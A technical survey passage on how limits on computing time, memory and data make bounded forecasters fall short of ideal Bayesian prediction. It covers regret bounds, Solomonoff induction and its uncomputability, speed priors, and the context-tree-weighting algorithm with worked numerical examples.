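# Bounded agents and ideal Bayesian prediction: how limits on computation, memory and data shape forecasts

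## The ideal Bayesian forecaster and what limits a real one

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a set of hypotheses about the process behind its observations, gives each hypothesis a probability, revises these probabilities as new observations come in, and forecasts by averaging what the hypotheses predict. Thomas Bayes set out the underlying idea in an essay published in 1763, two years after his death, and Pierre-Simon Laplace arrived at it, apparently independently, about a decade later. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) tell this history in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They call the fully consistent Bayesian reasoner a gold standard, but an unrealistic model of human beings, who would have to update perfectly at every instant. Real forecasters, human or machine, have limited computing time, memory and data. Statistics, economics, philosophy and computer science all study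 how much accuracy forecasters lose because of these limits and how they should forecast given them.

### The mixture forecast

In sequential prediction, symbols arrive one at a time, and before each one the forecaster states a probability for every symbol that could come next. The process that generates the symbols is the *environment*. It may be random, like a tossed coin, or settled in advance, like the order of a stacked pack of cards. A hypothesis is a complete candidate for the environment: hypothesis i assigns a probability μᵢ(x) to every finite sequence x. The forecaster gives it a *prior weight* wᵢ, its probability before any data, and the weights add up to one. All the hypotheses with positive prior weight form the *hypothesis class*, and the weighted average of their probabilities is the *mixture*:

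ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

After the sequence x, the forecast for a next symbol a is the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also writes this forecast as an average of the hypotheses' forecasts, each weighted by the hypothesis's posterior probability wᵢμᵢ(x)/ξ(x), which is its probability given the data so far. An *ideal Bayesian predictor* carries out this calculation exactly, however much computing time and memory it needs. A *bounded predictor* works under a fixed limit on computing time, memory or data.

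Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.8, and each hypothesis has a prior weight of one half. The first forecast for heads is 0.65. Four heads then come up in a row. The fair coin gives this run a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, the biased coin 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, and the mixture ξ their average, about 0.236. The posterior probability of the biased coin is 0.5 × 0.4096 / 0.236, or 0.868, which leaves 0.132 for the fair one. The forecast for a fifth head rises to 0.868 × 0.8 + 0.132 × 0.5, or 0.76, even though the prior weights in ξ have stayed fixed. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) points out that the mixture is an adaptive strategy, although its definition looks like a static average.

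### Log loss, regret and a bound on every sequence

Forecasters can be compared by their *log loss*, which is −log₂ p bits when the forecast gave probability p to what then happened. The loss is one bit if p was 1/2, two bits if p was 1/4, and zero if p was 1. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, give several reasons for preferring this measure. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses over a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. This total is also the compressed length of the data under an ideal code built on the forecasts. If a random source generates the data, forecasting its true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss.

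*Regret* is the extra cumulative loss of one predictor compared with another on the same data. On the run of four heads, the log loss is 4 bits for the fair-coin hypothesis, 1.29 for the biased-coin hypothesis and 2.08 for the mixture, so the mixture's regret against the better hypothesis is about 0.8 bits. *KL error*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected extra log loss from using one distribution when another is true. If the coin is biased, the opening forecast of 0.65 has a KL error of 0.078 bits on the next toss, and the forecast of 0.76 after four heads has an error of 0.0065 bits. If the coin is fair, the forecast of 0.76 has an error of 0.23 bits.

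Luck of this kind can hurt the mixture only so much. Take any hypothesis i in the class and any sequence x whatever:

1. ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x), because ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms and wᵢμᵢ(x) is one of them.
2. Hence −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).
3. The left side is the mixture's loss and −log₂ μᵢ(x) is the loss of hypothesis i, so the regret is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits.

Sterkenburg proves the bound in this way, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) uses the same short argument to justify averaging over models. For the two coins, the regret is at most one bit, no matter how many tosses there are. Four tails would bring the regret against the fair coin to 0.96 bits. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the limit rises to about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per observation over a million observations.

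The proof requires no assumptions about where the data come from, but it guarantees only that the mixture will predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself be poor. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if the class contains the true environment, the mixture's forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability one. They advise choosing the smallest class that contains the truth, since each superfluous hypothesis reduces the prior weight left for the others. With a continuous range of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin, their bound on the total error grows with the logarithm of the number of observations instead of staying constant. Classes that leave out the truth cause other problems, which a later case covers.

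Log loss does not count the computation needed to maintain a large hypothesis class, even one with a million hypotheses. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) finds the same omission in AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a mixture over every computable environment. AIXI's definition ranks policies by expected reward and leaves out the agent's own computation.

### Computing time, memory and data

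Computing time limits how many hypotheses a forecaster can consider. Two coins are easy to compare, but the number of hypotheses can grow explosively with the size of a problem. Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, takes an example from the psychologist John Anderson, whose ideal model of categorisation predicts an object's hidden feature by considering every way of grouping the objects seen so far. Ten objects allow 115,975 groupings, and twenty allow about 52 trillion. The number of combinations to check can also be huge when testing whether one's beliefs are consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with 140 logically independent beliefs, which allow about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false. An ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through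 them. The extreme case is the universal mixture over all computable environments, which no program can compute.

An ideal predictor also has to store everything in the evidence that bears on the forecast. For the two coins, this means the counts of heads and tails, which eventually grow too large for any fixed memory. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes a forecaster with fixed memory as a machine with S internal states. Each observation moves the machine from one state to another, and the current state is its only record of the past.

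The information theorists Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found the lowest long-run error probability that such a machine can approach when telling two coins apart. In the notation of Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, it is 1/(1 + √(γ^(S−1))), where S is the number of states and γ measures how well single tosses can distinguish the coins. With biases of 0.5 and 0.8, a head favours the biased coin by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a tail favours the fair coin by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Their product is γ = 4, so the error is 1/(1 + 2^(S−1)), which is one in three with two states, one in nine with four, and one in 513 with ten. Unlimited memory would bring it to zero. A counter that steps up on heads and down on tails comes closest to the limit. It leaves its top and bottom states only rarely, at random, and so spends nearly all its time where a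 mistake is least likely. Berg and colleagues consider only machines without a clock, because a clock is also a form of memory, and a machine given one in addition to its states needs only three states to make the error arbitrarily small.

A shortage of data, unlike limits on computation and memory, also constrains the ideal predictor. Telling apart hypotheses that make similar forecasts takes many observations, and more computation or memory does not reduce that number. If the coin is the biased one, each toss adds an average of 0.28 bits of evidence against the fair coin, so reaching odds of a thousand to one, or about ten bits, takes about 36 tosses. For a coin with bias 0.51, reaching the same odds against fairness takes about 35,000 tosses.

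A forecaster short of one resource can sometimes make up for it by using much more of another. In parity learning, the forecaster has to find a hidden string of n bits. Each observation consists of a random string of n bits and one extra bit, which records whether the number of places where the hidden and random strings both have a one is odd or even. A learner who stores roughly n observations can solve them as a system of linear equations, using memory on the order of n² bits. A learner with little more than n bits of memory can try one candidate string after another, but needs exponentially many observations. Ran Raz proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) that every method with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many observations. In the version that Berg and colleagues give, a learner with less than 40,000 bits of memory needs at least 2⁴⁰ observations,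 about a trillion, to find a string of 1,000 bits, while a learner with enough memory needs only about a thousand. Results this sharp are rare, and Berg and colleagues knew of no non-trivial problem for which anyone had worked out the complete trade-off between memory and data.

### How far from the ideal, and how good for the budget

Under log loss, a single number measures how far a bounded predictor falls short of the ideal Bayesian mixture. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) consider environments that occur with the frequencies of the prior. Any predictor's expected extra loss compared with the mixture is then exactly the KL error of using that predictor's probabilities when the mixture's are true. This error is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The mixture is therefore the best forecaster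 for someone who does not know which environment is the real one, though Genewein and colleagues add that computing it is often intractable. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) keeps the prior and the Bayesian objective unchanged and examines what an algorithm can implement.

We can also ask which predictor does best within given computational limits. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better at the same task. They contrast this with a program that would eventually compute the ideal answer, such as a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They suspect that such programs are poor starting points in the search for the best feasible one.

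Icard's simulations give this suspicion some support. In one of them, agents saw 30 objects with three yes-or-no features each and then guessed a hidden feature of another object. An agent that counted what it had seen before, and guessed at random about anything new, was right 65.4 per cent of the time. A much more laborious approximation of the ideal, which kept ten candidate groupings in play, was right 66.2 per cent of the time. If computation carries any noticeable penalty, counting is the better method. However, three such features allow only eight kinds of object, so after 30 observations an agent has little left to generalise about. After only three observations the counting agent came last, with 56.1 per cent against 60.8. On this evidence, how closely the best method that uses little computation resembles the ideal depends on how often the environment repeats itself. How much a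 forecaster should compute before answering is itself a decision problem, and it comes up again with human judgement.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that limited agents should approximate the ideal as well as they can, much as physicists begin with frictionless models. Critics reply that physicists later add the friction back, whereas many theorists of ideal agents treat their first results as final. This is a good objection to deriving instructions for limited forecasters directly from the ideal. But the ideal can still be used to measure forecasters, because it is informative to know how many bits a forecaster falls short by, even when closing the gap isn't worth the resources it would take.

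### Average and worst case

The shortfall that Genewein and colleagues compute is an average over environments, so it can be small even when the shortfall in one environment is large. If the fair coin has a prior weight of 0.99 and the biased coin 0.01, the log(1/w) bound allows a regret of 0.014 bits when the coin is fair and 6.6 bits when it is biased. The average of these bounds, weighted by the prior, is 0.08 bits. With equal weights, the bound is one bit for either coin, which is a higher average but a lower worst case. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) notes that for any finite class, the regret on the worst sequence need not exceed the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Berg and colleagues adopt the worst-case standard because it requires no assumption about which environments are common.

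In infinite classes the two standards can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) considers all binary sequences that are all zeros from some point on. A forecaster who always gives probability one half loses exactly n bits on the first n symbols of each. A mixture over the class does far better on every sequence in the long run, because its total loss on each sequence stays below some constant for that sequence. But any prior over infinitely many sequences puts nearly all its weight on finitely many of them, and the others get less than an even share. So for large n, the mixture loses more than n bits on the first n symbols of some sequence, and the excess grows without limit as n increases.

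Managoli and Prabhakaran replace each of the two coins with a range of biases and let an adversary who knows all the machine's past states pick a new bias from the range before every toss. With just one extra memory state, a machine with S + 1 states does at least as well against this adversary as the best S-state machine does on the hardest fixed pair of coins.

Ten cases follow: Solomonoff induction, the compression method known as context tree weighting, medical diagnosis networks, prediction from a short memory, forecasts of mathematical facts, cellular automata, neural networks trained to imitate the ideal forecaster, language models, human judgement, and forecasters whose hypothesis class excludes the truth. Together they cover all three limits, and in each case researchers have proved or measured how a limit worsens forecasts or how more of a resource improves them.

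## Solomonoff induction: an ideal that no program can carry out

The mixtures in the previous section average over hypotheses that someone chose beforehand, and if the choice is poor, even an ideal Bayesian predictor makes poor forecasts. In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a hypothesis class broad enough to make that choice unnecessary, because it includes every environment that a computer program can describe. His method, Solomonoff induction, has strong guarantees but requires more computation than any machine could supply, however fast.

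### A mixture over every computable environment

An environment is *computable* if some program can calculate, to any precision, the probability of any finite sequence in that environment. Fair coins, the digits of π, and a weather simulation with random disturbances are all computable. Programs are finite strings of bits, so one could in principle number them all, and a mixture can therefore give every computable environment a positive prior weight.

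Solomonoff gave more weight to environments with shorter programs. Let K be an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, here the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities on a fixed universal computer. The environment's prior weight is about 2^(−K), which is about one in a thousand for K = 10 and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for K = 100. These weights add up to at most one as long as no program is the beginning of another.

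*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) also describes the mixture as the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the sequence x when fair coin tosses supply the bits of its program. Ten tosses produce any given 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024, so short programs contribute most.

The log(1/w) bound limits this mixture's regret against any computable environment to about K bits on every sequence. If the data come from a deterministic process with K = 100, the mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most about 100 times, even if the sequence never ends.

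For random environments, *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a limit on the distance between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities. The squared error at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the true and forecast probabilities. It is never larger than the KL error in units of natural logarithms. The expected KL errors of successive forecasts add up to the expected regret, which is at most K bits, or 0.693K natural units, so the total expected squared error is also at most 0.693K. For K = 100 this is about 69, however many observations there are. If the true probability of a one is 0.5, a forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of about 0.01, so the expected number of errors of that size is at most about 6,800.

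Legg and colleagues compare the mixture with a forecaster that uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. If the true environment has prior weight w, their bound on this forecaster's total error is 21/w. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 2.7 × 10³¹, compared with 69 for the mixture. The actual error is often much smaller, but they point to examples in which it does grow in proportion to 1/w. A bounded predictor that saves memory by keeping only its most probable model therefore has a much weaker guarantee, even if that model eventually proves correct.

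All these limits on error assume that the true environment is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that limit statisticians. For instance, a world that contains another Solomonoff predictor falls outside the class, a problem discussed in a later case. One can avoid the assumption by comparing the mixture with other forecasters instead of with the truth. Every computable predictor corresponds to a computable environment, so the mixture does nearly as well as any computable predictor on any data. But then it matters whether the mixture is itself computable.

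### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that it cannot be. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who was developing a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam required a universal method to pick up every computable pattern eventually, and also required that a program be able to carry it out. No method can do both:

1. Take any computable predictor and begin with the empty sequence.
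2. Calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, 0 or 1. They add up to one, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. Append that symbol to the sequence.
3. Go back to step 2, and continue for ever.

These steps are themselves a program, so the sequence is computable. The predictor loses at least one bit on each symbol, so its total loss grows without limit. A program written for this sequence alone predicts it without loss, so the universal mixture would lose at most K bits in total. Every computable predictor has a sequence of this kind, so the universal mixture is not computable.

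The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. For example, a forecaster who follows Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a one as (ones so far + 1)/(symbols so far + 2). The first forecast is 1/2 for either symbol, and the procedure breaks the tie by choosing a zero. The forecast for a one is then 1/3, so the procedure chooses a one, the less likely symbol. That restores the tie, and the next symbol is a zero. The sequence continues 010101…, a pattern that is easy to predict. Adding a test for alternating symbols would fix this failure, but a different diagonal sequence would defeat the new predictor.

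### Levin's wider class

Solomonoff knew that no program could compute the mixture over computable environments, and he also proposed other versions. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, gave the theory a rigorous form that appears to avoid Putnam's argument.

No program can list all the members of the original class without also listing programs that get stuck. A program may print ten symbols and then compute forever without printing an eleventh, and no general test can detect this in advance. Levin widened the class to include such programs. In his class, the probabilities of a sequence's two continuations may add up to less than the probability of the sequence itself, because the output may stop there. A program can list all the members of this class and approximate their probabilities from below, by running more and more computations and adding up the weight of those that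 have produced the sequence so far. The mixture over the wider class can also be approximated from below, so it belongs to its own class, unlike any mixture over all computable environments.

But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, ξ(xa)/ξ(x). As the computation goes on, the approximations to both rise, so their ratio can rise or fall. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. Suppose that some program could. A second program could then write ones until the approximation shows that the forecast for another one is above 1/2, write a zero, and repeat this forever. Each run of ones must end, because the mixture would learn a sequence that continued with ones forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so the mixture should learn it too, but its forecast for a one is above 1/2 just before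 every zero, which is a contradiction.

A program can still produce a series of approximations that eventually converges on the right forecast. However, it cannot determine at any stage how close it is, and the next approximation may be worse than the last. Someone who needs a forecast by tomorrow has to stop at one of these approximations. If a program can determine when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, no program can carry out the procedure. A more powerful kind of machine would not help either, since Sterkenburg shows that the two diagonal proofs, between them, rule out a universal predictor at every higher level of computability.

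### Strong predictors have to be complex

Putnam's argument leaves open that a good predictor might fail only on extremely complicated sequences. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, examined how complicated those sequences have to be. His predictors have unlimited computing time, memory and data. Each names a single next symbol, and it learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Even a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts zero learns every sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however long and disorderly its beginning. Legg's theorems concern predictors that learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity.

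For every n, a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits learns all sequences with Kolmogorov complexity up to n. The predictor contains a number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. After k observations, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then finds one whose first k symbols match the data and predicts that program's next symbol. When k is small, these h programs may include some that later stop producing output, but when k is large enough, only the h programs that produce output forever get that far. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), it takes about n + 1 bits to write down.

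A much shorter predictor cannot do the same job. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The diagonal procedure yields a sequence on which p is always wrong. A program for this sequence needs only p and short code that reverses each prediction, so the sequence's complexity exceeds that of p by at most a fixed constant c. Because p does not learn this sequence, the sequence must have complexity greater than n. The complexity of p is therefore at least n − c. For n = 1,000, the shortest adequate predictor has between 1,000 and about 1,021 bits, apart from fixed constants.

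The predictor with h built in is useless to anyone who does not know h, and no general method can calculate h. Legg also proved that, for any consistent formal system able to express the claim, there is a threshold such that for any n above it, the system cannot prove of any particular program that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor. The search program would need only about log₂ n bits to specify n, so the predictor it found would have a description far shorter than n bits, which the previous theorem rules out. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

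The sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. One small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in under 2ⁿ steps from some point on. Given n observations, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that fits the data to make its forecast. After 100 observations, a single forecast requires up to 2²⁰² steps, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰. Limiting the time that sequences take to compute would not remove the need for complex predictors. Reversing a prediction takes almost no time, so Legg can repeat the diagonal argument with computing time included in the measure of complexity.

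### Penalising slow programs

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, a computable variant of Solomonoff's mixture that gives less weight to slow programs. Up to a constant factor, a program of length ℓ that takes t steps to print the sequence x adds 2^(−2ℓ)/t to the probability of x. Filan and colleagues introduced a version in which the program adds 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling its running time halves its contribution, just as adding one bit to its length does.

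The time penalty does only modest damage to the forecasts. Suppose that a 100-bit program generates a sequence and needs n² steps for the first n symbols. After a million symbols, the total log loss is at most 100 bits for the universal mixture and 140 bits for the variant, because log₂ of a million squared is about 40. For Schmidhuber's prior it is at most about 240 bits, since program length counts twice. The extra 40 bits grow only with the logarithm of n. The two priors differ more on random environments and in how long they take to compute:

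| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | Number of mistakes grows at most like log n | Number of mistakes grows at most like log n |
| Random environments with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time | No useful bound known in 2016 | Expected extra loss grows at most like √(n log n) |
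| Computing time, any sequence of length n | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| Computing time, sequences computable in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

Here polynomial time means a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The random environments show why counting program length twice matters. Describing the results of n fair coin tosses takes a program of about n bits, and Schmidhuber's prior counts that length as 2n bits. The resulting bound allows one extra bit of loss per toss, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspected that their result for random environments does not hold for his prior, but did not settle the question.

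The variant predicts more but takes far longer to compute. Filan and colleagues approximate either prior by running all programs in phases, each with roughly twice as many steps as the one before, and adding up the contributions they find. For Schmidhuber's prior, the contributions still missing after k phases total at most 2^(−k). In the variant, long programs that finish quickly can still contribute, and the missing part may be as large as 2/(k + 1). Leaving out smaller factors, a sequence of 20 symbols therefore takes about 40 phases under Schmidhuber's prior and about a million under the variant. The total number of steps grows roughly as 2^k.

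Neither speed prior can run in polynomial time on all sequences. If one could, its diagonal sequence would also be computable in polynomial time. The prior would then have to learn that sequence with few mistakes, but the sequence is constructed to make it wrong at every step. Filan and colleagues observe that the universal mixture and both speed priors each predict every sequence in some class, and for that reason do not belong to the class themselves.

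A forecaster can make predictions in polynomial time if it chooses a stricter limit on environments beforehand. Filan and colleagues compare their prior with a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk, who fixed a specific polynomial time limit for the environments and limited how fast their descriptions may grow. A single polynomial-time predictor can handle every environment within these limits. The guarantee does not cover environments that need slightly more time, so choosing the limit means making an assumption about the world.

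### A small experiment with program search

Short programs from a restricted language are few enough to search exhaustively. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, used such a search to test what a larger hypothesis class adds when the data stay the same. They built 11,250 deterministic rules for generating bits, including repeating patterns and rules that combine earlier bits. As targets, they picked 48 rules, 12 from each of four families, that the opening bits left ambiguous. Every predictor saw the first 16 bits of a target sequence and had to predict the next 64. For the predictors that searched for programs, the researchers limited the length of the rules' descriptions and raised that limit from 4 to 26 bits.

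The searching predictors became more accurate as the limit rose, although they saw the same 16 bits throughout. With the limit at 26 bits, an equally weighted average of all the rules that fitted the data predicted 74.8 per cent of the bits correctly. Weighting each description by 2 to the minus its length, as Solomonoff does, gave 65.4 per cent. A small neural network trained only on the 16 observed bits predicted 54.4 per cent correctly, little better than guessing. The comparison is unfair to the network, because the search had the true rule in its hypothesis class from the start.

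Equal weights beat Solomonoff's in this experiment, which is consistent with his guarantees. His weights guarantee a low average loss only if short rules really are more common, and the experimenters chose their targets evenly from four families. The worst-case guarantee doesn't help with so little data either. For a rule with a 26-bit description, it allows a regret of about 26 bits, whereas giving every symbol a probability of one half loses only 16 bits on the first 16 symbols. A third weighting, based on another estimate of complexity, came second in accuracy with 71.7 per cent but identified the exact continuation most often, for 37.5 per cent of the targets against 16.7 per cent with equal weights. With only 48 targets, the ranking may not carry over to other rules. The experiment also limited description length but not computing time, and Zenil and colleagues leave a comparison using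 equal amounts of computation to future work.

### Is it a useful ideal?

The choice of weights is a difficulty for the full theory too, because K depends on the universal computer. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so two measures of K differ by at most a constant, but that constant may be large. If the program is 200 bits long, an environment with K = 100 on one computer may have K = 300 on another, which triples its error bound. After ten zeros, a mixture based on one computer may favour more zeros while a mixture based on another favours a switch to ones, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either computer.

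Defenders reply that the disagreement fades as data accumulate. Any two universal mixtures give positive probability to each other's hypotheses, and their forecasts converge with probability one. Defenders answer the separate complaint that no program can compute the mixture by saying that programs can approximate it. Sterkenburg reports an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth (2023) that they cannot use both replies together. Each computable approximation has a diagonal sequence that it never learns, and these sequences may differ between two approximations. If the data follow the first predictor's diagonal sequence, the second may learn it while the first never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so their forecasts need not converge with more data.

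Defenders could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. But that would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to make unnecessary. They could also say that the uncomputable mixture represents their real beliefs and that the approximation is just a tool for working them out. Yet a physical forecaster probably can't hold beliefs that no physical process could use. The dilemma doesn't affect the error bounds, but it does refute the idea that a practical version would be as universal as the original.

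In 1997 Solomonoff described his method as a kind of gold standard for induction, useful even though no program can compute it. A forecaster can approximate it by limiting program length and running time, and the result approaches the full mixture as those limits go to infinity. On this view, bounded forecasters have a fixed target, and more resources bring them closer to it. Researchers have applied the idea by training neural networks on the outputs of random programs, as described in a later case. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction. They compare his prior with the axioms of set theory, in which all of mathematics can be formulated. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests that such a framework may help little with a particular problem, since knowing the axioms of set theory rarely shows anyone how to find a proof.

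Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's ideal can guide anyone. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal computer and choose finite limits so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture. We therefore can't judge how good a forecaster is from the fact that it approximates the ideal. The theory doesn't show which approximations do better on a realistic amount of data, and none of them has the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. In his view, the remaining advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible.

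Sterkenburg argues that every predictor favours sequences that are simple in some description language, so advising forecasters to give simpler hypotheses more weight, as defenders would, excludes no predictor until someone argues for a particular language. He also questions whether simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's mixture. The same family of mixtures results if the universal computer's random input comes from a suitable biased source instead of fair coin tosses, and then a program's length no longer determines its weight. The proofs of reliability rely on every hypothesis in the class having some positive weight.

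This criticism is convincing as practical advice, and the experiment with 48 targets illustrates it: the weights that worked best depended on how the experimenters had chosen the rules. The ideal is still useful as a measure. Once a universal computer is fixed, K bits is a definite limit on the mixture's extra loss compared with a given computable predictor. Under the speed priors, a time penalty adds only a logarithmic amount to that limit for sequences computable in polynomial time. For a forecaster with deadlines, Sterkenburg recommends giving up the search for universality and thinking hard about which restrictive assumptions suit the data.

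## Context tree weighting: exact Bayesian prediction at low cost

The ideal forecast is easy to compute under some restrictive assumptions, such as that the next symbol depends only on the last few. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) presents an algorithm for compressing binary data that averages exactly over every model of this kind, up to a chosen memory length. Earlier compression methods used the data to pick a single model and relied on tuning constants that make no difference in the long run but matter greatly for sequences of realistic length. In 1984, Boris Ryabko had suggested averaging over models, but the known ways of doing it required complicated updates.

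### Context trees

The number of past symbols a forecaster needs may depend on what those symbols are. In an example from Willems and colleagues, the probability that the next symbol is a one is 0.1 if the last symbol was a one. If the last symbol was a zero, the probability also depends on the symbol before it, and is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. We can draw this as a tree that branches on the last symbol, with the branch for zero splitting again on the symbol before. Its three leaves are the contexts 1, 10 and 00, each with its own probability of a one. A model with a fixed memory of D symbols needs 2^D such probabilities, whereas a context tree splits only where the extra symbol changes the probability.

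The forecaster knows neither the shape of the tree nor the probabilities at its leaves. For the probabilities, Willems and colleagues use the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context so far, the forecast is

probability of a zero = (a + 1/2)/(a + b + 1), probability of a one = (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).

Laplace's rule of succession adds 1 to each count instead of 1/2. Both rules are exact Bayesian mixtures over every possible bias of a coin, but Laplace's prior is uniform. The KT prior puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1, so the KT estimator loses less on lopsided data. On a run of 100 ones, for example, it loses 4.1 bits and Laplace's rule loses 6.7. The KT estimator's regret against any fixed bias is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits on every sequence of n symbols.

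### One multiplication in place of thousands

To average over tree shapes, the algorithm stores two probabilities at every node s of a full tree of depth D. P_e(s) is the probability that the KT estimator gives to all the symbols that have followed context s. P_w(s) is a weighted probability. At depth D it equals P_e(s), and everywhere else

P_w(s) = ½ P_e(s) + ½ P_w(0s) P_w(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that reach one symbol further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at s and the second covers those that split there. At the root, P_w is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence, so the forecast is the ratio of its values with and without the next symbol.

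The prior behind this formula amounts to growing a tree by tossing a fair coin at each node above depth D to decide whether to stop or split. With D = 3, the tree with leaves 1, 10 and 00 takes five tosses, two for splits and three for stops, so its prior weight is 1/32.

There are 2 possible trees for D = 1, then 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for D = 2 to 5. Each number is one more than the square of the previous one, because a tree is either a bare root or a root with two subtrees. At D = 8 there are about 2 × 10⁴⁵ trees. Yet a new symbol changes the numbers only at the D + 1 nodes on the path that matches the recent past, six for D = 5 and nine for D = 8.

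The distributive law reduces the computation. For D = 5, a tree that splits at the root combines one of 677 subtrees on the left with one of 677 on the right. Computing each pair's contribution separately would take 458,329 multiplications. But if each contribution is a left-hand factor times a right-hand factor, the total is the sum of the left factors times the sum of the right factors. The recursion uses this shortcut at every node.

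The contributions factor in this way partly because every symbol follows exactly one leaf's context, so a tree's probability for the data is a product over its leaves. The other reason is that the prior treats the two sides as independent, both in the coin tosses that determine their shapes and in the probabilities at their leaves. A prior that allowed at most ten leaves in total would break the recursion, because the number allowed on the left would depend on the number used on the right.

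The coins can also be biased. For example, with D = 4, stopping probabilities of 1/677 at the root and 1/26, 1/5 and 1/2 at the next three levels give all 677 trees equal weight. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) develops exact recursive algorithms for another family of priors.

Memory grows by at most D + 1 nodes per symbol until all 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes exist. Willems and colleagues count each arithmetic operation as one step, although the exact probabilities need more digits as the sequence lengthens.

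### A worked example

The alternating sequence 0101010 belongs to the pattern that Putnam's procedure constructs against Laplace's rule. Take D = 1, treat the first zero as given, and let the algorithm process the remaining six symbols, 101010:

| Node | Symbols that followed | Zeros, ones | P_e | P_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 0 | 111 | 0, 3 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Context 1 | 000 | 3, 0 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
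| Root | 101010 | 3, 3 | 5/1024 | 105/2048 |

For context 0, the KT forecasts for the three ones are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, and their product is 5/16. The tree that splits gives the whole string a probability of 5/16 × 5/16 = 25/256, which is twenty times the 5/1024 from the bare root. The average of the two is 105/2048. The posterior probability of the split after six symbols is therefore 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

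The last symbol was a zero. If a one comes next, the P_e of context 0 falls from 5/16 to 5/16 × 7/8 = 35/128, and the root's P_e falls to 5/2048. The P_e of context 1 stays at 5/16. The root's new P_w is ½ × 5/2048 + ½ × 35/128 × 5/16 = 45/1024, and dividing it by the previous P_w, 105/2048, gives a forecast of 6/7 for a one. Averaging the two trees' forecasts directly gives the same result, since 20/21 × 7/8 + 1/21 × 1/2 = 6/7.

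### What ignorance of the tree costs

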